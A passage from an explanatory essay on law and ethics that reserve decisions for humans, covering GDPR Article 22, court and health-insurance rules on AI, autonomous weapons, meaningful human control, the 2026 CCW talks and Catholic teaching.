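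The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only once it has one. Two parliamentary committees share the work, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the data-protection and online-privacy parts of the package in its *Ranking*. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which now looks out of reach. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree.

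This dispute matters little to the claimant, since the city would rely on an authorising law under every version. It matters more when she applies for a loan to cover the missing payments.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations there may now make significant decisions by machine without relying on one of the three exceptions, if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provide safeguards. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

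A British council would therefore face different rules for different benefits. If the agent read a claimant's medical scans, the council would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. If the agent decided a claim for help with rent using only income and savings, the council would need none of these, though the claimant might lose just as much money.

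In return, British law requires the same safeguards whatever the legal basis for the decision. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a machine stops a claimant's payments under a law that authorises automated decisions, the Act itself gives the claimant these rights, whereas the text of Article 22 leaves them to the authorising law.

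The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling contributed to the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which they could use to exclude rubber-stamping or to accept fairly minimal review.

EU and UK law both let the state use the benefits agent if legislators provide for it. In the EU, an organisation must qualify for an exception before it lets a machine decide, but in the UK it usually only has to let people challenge the decision afterwards.

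### Why the law is weaker than the moral claim

Someone who believes in non-delegable decisions would require a human to decide certain grave matters. Article 22 covers a much wider range of decisions, including many about loans and job applications that few people would call non-delegable. Its exceptions have little to do with how grave the matter is. Only a few EU and national laws forbid automated decisions outright in particular fields.

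The difference is clearest when the claimant has consented. Suppose she also has private disability insurance, and when she bought it she explicitly agreed in writing to automated decisions about future claims, including decisions based on her medical records. Five years later, the insurer's AI agent stops her payments. If her consent was valid, it satisfies both the general exception and the special rule on health data. This removes the objection to letting a machine decide, even though she loses the same kind of income for the same medical reason as in the benefits case.

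Someone who defends a waivable right to a human decision might accept this in principle, but would want to know whether the insurer offered her a human decision on reasonable terms and whether she understood what she was giving up. The GDPR partly addresses these concerns by requiring consent to be free and informed, and regulators must take into account whether the insurer unnecessarily made consent a condition of cover. Even so, she signed while she was healthy and had no particular decision in mind. She may withdraw her consent at any time, but withdrawal does not undo a decision the insurer has already made lawfully.

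Under the absolute version of the moral claim, consent cannot make a machine's decision acceptable, because if using a machine to decide about a person treats her as a mere object, her agreement would not change that.

The exception for authorised decisions is just as hard to reconcile with the moral claim. A moral right against the state ought to limit what a parliament may do, but a parliament can remove this protection by passing a law with suitable safeguards. In every case, the person is left with something closer to a right to challenge a machine's decision than a right to avoid one. This fits Martini and Nink's reading of the object formula quite well, but it would not satisfy Susienka.

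### Has the right failed?

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the Oxford legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl examines the purposes people have given for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He would replace the general right with several ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions, which he describes as human involvement before, after and above the loop. He does not think that putting more humans in the loop would solve the problem.

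Before the loop, the city could ask disabled residents whether to use the agent and what notice people should get before their payments stop. After the loop, an official could take up complaints and reverse decisions. Above it, a regulator could monitor the agent for errors and suspend it. These measures could help far more people than an officer who signs one letter at a time. For instance, a rule that nobody loses payments in December without a phone call would protect every claimant, including those who never complain.

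His verdict on dignity is harder to assess, because the right could have failed for either of two reasons. A human decision might protect dignity, but Article 22 has exceptions that mean people rarely get one, which would be a reason to strengthen it. Or involving a human might do little for anyone's dignity, in which case a stronger Article 22 would fail too. Adams-Prassl's remedy fits the second explanation better. Someone persuaded by Susienka would favour the first, because the claimant could be consulted in advance and heard afterwards without anyone having considered, before her money stopped, how that would affect her.

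Scholars also disagree about whether there should be a new human right to a human decision. Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argued for one in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023). Huq rejects a general right of this kind and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban instead defend a right to challenge decisions by AI and set out how institutions could make it effective.

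A human right in a treaty or constitution would have one clear advantage over Article 22, because it would restrict what legislators could authorise. EU legislators can rewrite the GDPR, as the Digital Omnibus shows, and national parliaments can already authorise exceptions to Article 22. Existing rights to a fair hearing, privacy and equal treatment impose some limits, but a city could respect all of them and still let a machine make the decision.

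Most human rights allow limits that are necessary and proportionate. If the new right did too, the city would point to the 500 wrong decisions a year that its agent avoids, and judges would have to decide how many errors to accept for the sake of having a human decide. If the right allowed no limits, like the right not to be tortured, judges would not have to weigh those errors, but its supporters would need to show that a correct letter from a machine belongs in the same category as torture.

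## Which decisions does the law reserve for humans?

Article 22 of the GDPR covers significant decisions of almost every kind and then allows exceptions. Other rules apply to one kind of decision, such as a prison sentence or a refusal to pay for surgery, and require a human to make it. These rules seem closer to the moral idea, but they support it only if lawmakers' reason for requiring a human would still apply to a machine as accurate as the benefits agent.

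### Risk scores in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

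In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

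These limits are easy to satisfy. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the higher court accepted this. A judge who had relied heavily on a score could probably find other reasons for the same sentence.

Most of the court's worries were about accuracy. Nobody had tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, some studies suggested racial bias, and the company kept its weighting of the factors secret. The court expected that better tools and data might remove these concerns. But one of its objections would apply even if the forecasts were perfect. COMPAS predicts reoffending, while a sentence is also meant to punish, and a prediction does not show how much punishment someone deserves. The court therefore called the tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence. This objection is to using a forecast for the wrong purpose, so it would not apply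 to a program that could also weigh blame.

### Judges who reserve judging

China's Supreme People's Court went much further in *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which forbids AI to decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. The same article makes whoever decides a case accountable for it. The opinion is court policy, and a survey by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government found no dedicated Chinese legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The policy still stands. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

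The opinion also encourages courts to develop software that helps draft legal documents and warns of departures from the usual standards of judgment. A judge who receives a warning after rejecting the software's suggestion can still decide the case herself, but she has a good reason to accept the suggestion next time.

The High Court of Kerala, India, adopted a similar ban for its district courts in July 2025. Judges may not use AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", Bar and Bench reported in *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. The policy's stated reason is that judges are fully responsible for their judgments. Courts may use approved tools for translation and scheduling if people check the results, and must keep a record of every use. Gujarat's High Court has since adopted its own policy, according to TaxGuru.

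Colombia's rule came from a case in which a mother asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from health charges and to make his insurer pay for transport to his therapy. The appeal judge found for her, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions and copied its answers into his judgment. The Corte Constitucional, in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), held that the judge had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before using ChatGPT. It criticised him for explaining too little about the tool and for including information that was not entirely accurate.

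The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts, published an official guide to the ruling. The guide describes interpreting the facts, weighing the evidence and deciding the case as "indelegables e irremplazables" (non-delegable and irreplaceable). If an AI decides a case without a judge's own assessment, the decision is invalid. One of the twelve principles the court gave judges is that AI must not substitute for human rationality. The guide explains that replacing a person's action and responsibility is an "ethical and legal impossibility".

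That is close to the dignity argument and does not depend on error rates. But the court also relied on the risks of bias and invented information, and it expected judges to reassess its guidance as technology and the law change. It is hard to tell how much of the rule would remain without those risks.

A later Colombian case shows how easily a complaint about AI can hide a more familiar one about prejudgment. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a defendant whose lawyers found a draft judgment in the court's digital file before the trial had ended. The draft convicted him, sentenced him to 18 years and showed signs of AI use. The Supreme Court of Justice upheld his rights to due process and an impartial trial. He would have had much the same complaint if a clerk had typed the draft, since somebody had written up his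 conviction before hearing his defence.

Under *Recital 61* (2024), part of the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, the final decision in a court "must remain a human-driven activity", but the binding part of the Act contains no matching ban. It only classifies AI that helps judges interpret and apply the law as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. Guidance from the European Commission also puts software that drafts suggestions for a judge's final decision in this category, so courts may use it.

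Even these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The recital justifies the high-risk label by the risks of bias, error and opacity, but gives no reason why a human must make the final decision.

### Refusals of medical care

Some American states have reserved certain health insurance decisions for humans. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, provides that an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Californian law already barred unqualified people from refusing care on these grounds, so the act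 mainly clarified that software counts as unqualified.

Insurers may still let AI approve treatment. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harmful mistakes, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but a mistaken refusal can kill the patient. It makes less sense on Susienka's view, because approving a risky operation can change a patient's life as much as refusing it, and she would want a person to bear the weight of either decision.

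The lawmakers' explanations support the first reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1120* (2024), accepted that AI can be far more accurate than people, but warned that it can also learn misleading patterns. In a study of pneumonia, one of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients because they had died less often than other patients. They had done so only because hospitals had always given them extra care. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, likewise warned of "erroneous or biased decisions" in his office's statement, *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*.

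When an insurer in California refuses care, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The patient does not get the number. This requirement would be useful even if the machine were always right, because it makes a named person answerable to the doctor for the refusal.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from "any other source", which rules out rubber-stamping a nurse's advice as well as a computer's. The law never mentions AI, although it is often described as a ban on AI refusals. An earlier version explicitly banned them, but the legislature replaced the ban with the review requirement. The law took effect after 30 June 2026.

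Doctors' associations pushed for both laws. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, while three insurers' associations opposed it unless legislators removed the requirement for a clinician's final approval. The Arizona Medical Association says in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) that it introduced the Arizona bill, and argues that patients need nuanced judgment and compassion. Doctors have a professional interest in these laws, but that does not make their arguments wrong, and they do see the results of bad refusals. Compassion is still a weak reason to require a doctor here, because the insurer's doctor usually knows the patient only from a file and must decide whether the treatment is medically necessary.

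Illinois has come closest to writing Weizenbaum's objection to machine psychotherapy into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public and forbids that professional to leave therapeutic decisions to AI. The bill as introduced, *HB1806*, already contained both rules. According to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI*, the legislature passed the bill unanimously, and therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as taking notes.

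Weizenbaum feared that a program would lead patients to see themselves as objects. The Illinois General Assembly gave a more ordinary reason for its act, to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The word "unregulated" leaves open whether a tested and licensed system might one day be acceptable. The act also aims to respect faith-based support, so a pastor with no clinical training may still counsel a grieving parishioner. Legislators were evidently willing to let people accept some help from unqualified humans, though a pastor does not usually claim to provide psychotherapy, and the act mostly governs who may make that claim.

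### Discretion in German administration

*The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* points out that the EU's Act does not directly address how public authorities may use AI in discretionary decisions. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority could use a computer alone to grant a permit that every resident of a street is entitled to, but not to decide whether someone must demolish an illegally built garage, if the law leaves that choice to the authority.

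The exclusion applies however accurate the machine is. German lawyers usually explain it by saying that discretion requires someone to assess the individual case, which resembles Tasioulas's point that many decisions have no single best answer. But the rule depends on the legal form of a decision, not on how much the person stands to lose. It would reserve the decision on a small discretionary grant for a human, but let a machine withdraw a licence that someone needs to earn a living if a law permitted automation and left the authority no discretion.

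It would not help the claimant in the benefits case either, because Germany regulates social benefits under a separate code. Section 31a of that code's tenth book allows fully automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person raises and that the automatic process would miss. It would clearly have to consider the claimant's second letter, about the other patient's scans. Her third letter, about Christmas, contains no new fact that bears on whether she still qualifies for benefits.

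### Nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It does not define human control or allow either country to inspect the other's systems.

The published wording gives no reason for the commitment. One obvious possibility is accuracy. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But many people would want a human to decide even if the warning system never erred, so that someone could refuse. The dignity argument does little to explain this preference. Susienka asks the decision-maker to consider what a decision will do to a particular person's life, and no president could do that for everyone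 in a city.

### Utah's prescriptions and AI arbitration

Some authorities are instead opening reserved decisions to machines. American states have long left prescribing to licensed clinicians, but in January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. In October the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. At first a physician must approve every prescription, but in later stages physicians only check the AI's decisions after it has made them.

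Utah's approach is the opposite of the Chinese court's. Utah uses the physician's approval to check whether the machine works, and stops requiring it once the machine has worked often enough. Few people would call the choice of an acne cream non-delegable, so the pilot does not contradict the moral view. Renewing a heart drug is more serious, but a clinician made the original decision to prescribe it.

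In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and at its launch a human arbitrator had to review each award before it became final. Recognition respect matters little in an invoice dispute between two building firms, and the firms chose this procedure themselves. If a human decision is a right that people may waive, their consent is enough. The EU is more cautious. The AI Act's recitals treat AI that helps arbitrators apply the law as high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

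### How many rules would survive an accurate machine?

The table sorts the ten rules by the main reasons that lawmakers, judges or sponsors gave for them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main reasons given | Independent of accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Binding in the state | Accuracy, bias, the purposes of sentencing | Mostly no |
| T-323, Colombia | Binding on judges | Accountability, human rationality, accuracy | Yes, in part |
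| Kerala policy | Binding on district courts | Accountability | Yes |
| Chinese court opinion | Court policy | Accountability | Yes |
| EU recital 61 | Not binding by itself | None for the human decision | Unclear |
| California SB 1120 | In force | Accuracy, bias, doctors' expertise | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 | In force | Accuracy, doctors' judgment and compassion | Mostly no |
| Illinois therapy act | In force | Professional qualifications | Mostly no |
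| German section 35a | In force | Individual assessment | Probably |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | None | Unclear |

Three of the ten rules clearly rest at least partly on a claim that would still hold if machines improved, and the German rule probably does too. Only Colombia's comes close to a dignity argument, and even there the court wrote more about what judging requires than about what the person before the judge is owed.

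The usual reason in the other two is accountability, which justifies something weaker than a ban. It explains why a judge must take responsibility for a judgment, but she could do that for an AI's draft she had checked carefully. Kerala's judges could reply that it is unfair to hold someone fully responsible for a decision she did not reach herself. That is a reasonable point, but it protects the judge, and the litigant benefits only if being responsible makes her think harder about the case.

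Judges also wrote all three of these rules, which are about their own work. They may understand better than anyone what a litigant loses when no person has judged her case, but they have positions to protect, as doctors do. No legislature in the table has reserved a decision on the clear ground that even a correct decision by a machine would wrong the person it concerns.

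## What does meaningful human control require?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have asked governments to adopt that ground for decisions to kill. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular attack. Early critics worried mainly that such weapons would hit the wrong people. But the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Anyone who still wanted a ban needed an argument that applied even to accurate machines. This is largely why the dignity argument took its modern form in writing about weapons, although Weizenbaum had made a version about judges and psychiatrists decades earlier.

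### Killing without weighing a life

The philosopher Peter Asaro begins *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) with the human right not to be killed arbitrarily. He argues that killing even a lawful target is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether there is good reason to kill in the circumstances. He compares this to due process in court, where a defendant is owed a judgment on his case as well as the right verdict. The laws of war require soldiers to judge who is a fighter and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive, and Asaro thinks such rules presuppose a human interpreter. He concludes that states and individuals have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force.

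Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented the argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. In his report, he called on states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal robots until they had agreed on rules. Much of the report concerned accuracy and accountability, but Heyns also asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He thought that a human who decides to kill has to take on some responsibility for the death while deliberating, and that delegating the decision removes this deliberation. He wrote that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people.

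Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) focuses more on the relationship between attacker and victim. Sparrow follows Thomas Nagel in holding that even enemies must treat each other as persons. A rifleman who shoots at an enemy soldier is at least responding to him as an opponent. Sparrow doubts that an officer who releases a robot has any such relationship with the people it later kills, since she may not know they exist.

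All three writers object that a machine can kill someone without anyone having weighed that person's life. George Orwell's essay on the Spanish Civil War illustrates what they think would be lost. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not shoot, partly because of the trousers, though the laws of war would have allowed it. A weapon that followed those laws perfectly would have fired, unless someone had programmed it to spare a soldier in that situation.

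### Is a shell more dignified?

In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomy makes a weapon a threat to dignity. For someone under attack, he argues, it makes no difference whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. Living under the constant threat of air attack may well violate people's dignity, but aircraft with human pilots can impose the same threat. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, has more sympathy with the campaign against these weapons. But in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), she finds it hard to show that they violate dignity more than other ways of killing do, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

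Birnbacher is probably right about what the victim experiences, but the dignity argument is about the attacker's respect for the victim. The comparison with older weapons is harder to answer. A gunner fires at map coordinates ten kilometres away and may never learn who was there. A landmine can lie in the ground for years and kill whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to weigh each life, much ordinary warfare violates it. More than 150 states have banned mines, though mainly because mines go on maiming civilians after a war ends. Defenders of the dignity argument could accept that mines also violate dignity, but few would want to say the same about all artillery.

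A better reply is that the gunner, or her commander, has at least decided on this particular attack. She must consider who is likely to be at those coordinates, and the shell lands within a minute or so, before much has changed. An autonomous weapon may choose its target two hours after launch, in circumstances that nobody considered.

The philosopher Linda Eggert's *Autonomised Harming* (2023) points to another difference. It starts from the fact that artificial agents have no rights or duties, whereas we normally judge whether harming someone is permissible by the rights and duties of those involved. A shell has no duties either, but it does not select whom to harm. When a program makes that selection, we cannot ask, as we normally would, whether the person who made it met their duties, because no person made it. Eggert does not think this settles the matter, because machines might also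 bring about better outcomes, and she examines how to weigh these against the moral requirements that delegation may compromise.

Sparrow accepts that what counts as disrespect in war is partly a matter of convention, as it is with the treatment of enemy corpses. This weakens his version of the dignity argument, because people might come to see being killed by a machine as no more insulting than being killed by a shell.

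The reply about the gunner seems the most promising, but it implies that a shell and an autonomous weapon differ only in degree. The difference depends on how much the weapon determines after the last human decision, and on how well the human could foresee what it would do.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons, by which it meant more than a formal power to approve or stop an attack. The phrase spread quickly, partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

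The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it comes from a process in her that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this theory of moral responsibility to whole systems of people and machines, which gave them two conditions for meaningful human control.

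The first requirement is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the people from the result. We can test this by imagining a good reason not to act, such as a child walking into the target area, and asking whether the system would then behave differently.

The second condition, tracing, requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person who helped design it or who uses it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, or at least be in a position to. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to his decision to drink before driving.

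Having a person press a button does not automatically satisfy either condition. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to approve a target that appears on her screen as a red square. She has the formal power to refuse, but she cannot see the reasons for refusing and may not know how the software chose the target.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons, so a weapon that carries out a commander's cruel orders exactly does not meet it. But the condition leaves open whose reasons count, and people disagree about what morality requires. An engineer therefore cannot certify that a weapon meets the condition without taking a position on ethics.

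### A loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, sometimes for hours, then dives at a target and explodes. Some wait for an operator to choose the target, while others, such as Israel's Harpy, can home in on radar signals by themselves. Suppose a commander sends one of these to circle over ten square kilometres for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it detects.

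The munition responds to one relevant reason, that an enemy radar is a military target. If an ambulance stops beside the radar an hour into the mission, an officer who saw it would wait, but the munition dives anyway, so it fails the tracking condition. Engineers could try to fix this by adding a camera that recognises ambulances. The commander could also limit the mission to ten minutes over empty desert. This wouldn't make the munition more sophisticated, but there would be fewer relevant reasons that it could fail to respond to. Whether a weapon is under meaningful human control therefore depends on its mission as well as its design.

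Now suppose the munition cannot tell some weather radars from military ones. The engineer knows this but doesn't know where the army will use the munition. The commander knows there is a weather station nearby but doesn't know about the flaw. Neither knows enough to understand the risk, so the tracing condition fails too. The manufacturer could correct this by telling commanders about the flaw and training them to plan around it.

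With both corrections, the munition might well meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. It could still kill three radar technicians whom nobody had thought about individually. Asaro would not accept this, because he wants a human to judge each use of lethal force. The two conditions help ensure that someone is responsible for a death, but a person can be responsible without having weighed the life that was lost.

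Tracking is much harder to achieve when the target is a person, who may be wounded or trying to surrender. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking those laws.

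### The benefits agent under the same conditions

The city's agent does fairly well on tracking. It reconsidered when the claimant pointed out that it had read another patient's report, so it responds to reasons about whether she qualifies. It did not respond to the fact that it was stopping a sick woman's income the week before Christmas without a phone call. The city could require a call and a month's notice, but the agent might still miss reasons nobody had foreseen.

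To meet the tracing condition, an official would need to understand that the agent sometimes confuses patients who share a name, and accept that claimants may rightly blame her when it does. An official whom the city named only to give claimants someone to sue would not meet this condition.

So the city could satisfy both conditions without an officer reading any file before the payments stop. Each decision would still count as solely automated under the General Data Protection Regulation, because Article 22 concerns human involvement in the individual decision, while tracking and tracing apply to the system as a whole. Conversely, an officer might consider a file carefully enough to satisfy the law without understanding how the agent selected the evidence in it. How often human reviewers achieve real control is a separate, empirical question.

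Susienka would not be satisfied either, because nobody would have borne the moral weight of stopping this woman's payments. Meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, therefore allows a machine to make decisions that Susienka would reserve for a person.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties make their main decisions by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument". These elements are not legally binding.

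The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes the definition much broader, and might even cover sensors that only feed data to a weapon. The word also appears to close a gap that Article 22 leaves open. An army could not take a weapon outside the definition just by having someone approve each strike, if the weapon could strike without that approval.

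The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the other elements at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They confirm that the laws of war apply, require control and human judgment, reduce risks over a weapon's life, and deal with responsibility. One of them resembles the tracing condition because it requires that it be possible to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The chair had weakened this requirement the day before the group adopted the report. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text requires only that understanding be possible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same allowance.

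Delegates fought hardest over the human's role. The July draft required "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to put "human" before both nouns, but the phrase became "control and human judgment", which does not specify who or what exercises the control. The word "meaningful" is also missing. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a September side event whose title mentions "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

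The report is based on the laws of war, and none of the elements the chair listed concerns dignity. It requires human control and judgment as a means of complying with those laws, so the case for this requirement would weaken if a weapon could comply without it. In an earlier update of the draft, the chair had moved the requirement from the section on existing law to one on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Türkiye nevertheless said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase on control and judgment creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting, where it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and applied the outcome objection to weapons, arguing that they could reduce the harm done in war.

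Dignity motivates many supporters of a treaty, including the Holy See. The convention's preamble also refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", which gives the moral argument some basis in law. But even for the rule that would come closest to a moral ban, the arguments made in Geneva are mostly legal. The ICRC asked the experts to prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, wording that closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2021 it had recommended a ban on targeting people, partly on ethical grounds, but its 2026 working paper relied on the risk of unlawful killings, use by police forces, and the spread of such weapons to criminals and terrorists. The experts' July draft contained no such ban.

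The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with these elements. By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was then weakened in closed meetings. In Løvold's account, the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

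States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open, and any state can block the result. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. On 3 December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), it again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with landmines, but Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive and would be unlikely to join.

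### From weapons to civilian decisions

Some of the case against autonomous weapons depends on the fact that they kill. If the object formula gives people a right to respond to what a state does to them, a person killed by a weapon can use that right only before the attack, and in war he rarely has the chance. The attacker's deliberation is then the only consideration he will get. The claimant can contest the decision afterwards and recover her money if she is right, though she cannot recover a flat she lost in the meantime. A refusal of urgent surgery is closer to the weapons case, because an appeal may come too late.

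The argument about weighing a life is in one respect stronger outside war. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy fighters because of which side they are on, without asking what each has done, and an army does not owe its enemies reasons. That is why the comparison with shells is awkward for Asaro and Sparrow. A criminal court, however, owes each defendant a judgment on his own conduct, usually with reasons, so nobody can defend a machine judge by pointing out that courts already sentence people without judging them individually.

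A benefits office falls between the two. When the city raises everyone's payments by 2% in April, it acts on thousands of people without considering any of them individually, and nobody objects. Stopping one woman's income because of her scans is a decision about her, and she can reasonably expect the city to consider her case. But an officer applying the medical test has no room for the kind of restraint Orwell showed.

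## What do the Catholic Church and other faiths teach?

Religious writers would probably call Orwell's restraint mercy, and mercy is one of the Catholic Church's main reasons for keeping some decisions away from machines. Since 2024, two popes have told governments that people should make certain decisions themselves. Jewish, Muslim, Protestant, Orthodox and Buddhist writers have reached partly similar conclusions from different starting points.

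### From Francis to Leo XIV

Pope Francis used his peace message for 2024 to call for an international treaty on AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), he thought that technology lacking compassion, mercy, morality and forgiveness was too dangerous to develop unchecked. In June 2024 he warned G7 leaders that people would have no hope if they had to depend on the choices of machines, and asked for proper human control over those choices because "human dignity itself depends on it".

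His main civilian example was a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home by predicting whether he will reoffend. Francis feared that judges would in effect let the program decide the man's future. DailyAI's *Pope Francis addresses world leaders on AI ethics at G7 event* (2024) quotes him as saying that "human beings are always developing and can surprise us with their actions," which he thought a machine could not take into account.

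He also said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). Read literally, that would prevent even a cash machine from approving a withdrawal, so the Church still had to say which decisions he meant.

In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that treats intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his image. The social ethicist Alexander Filipović describes the note as a summary of earlier statements by the pope and Vatican authorities. Pope Francis died that April, and in May 2026 his successor, Leo XIV, devoted an encyclical to AI. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* points out that an encyclical, a papal letter on Church teaching, carries more authority than a note from Vatican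 departments.

### What the encyclical forbids

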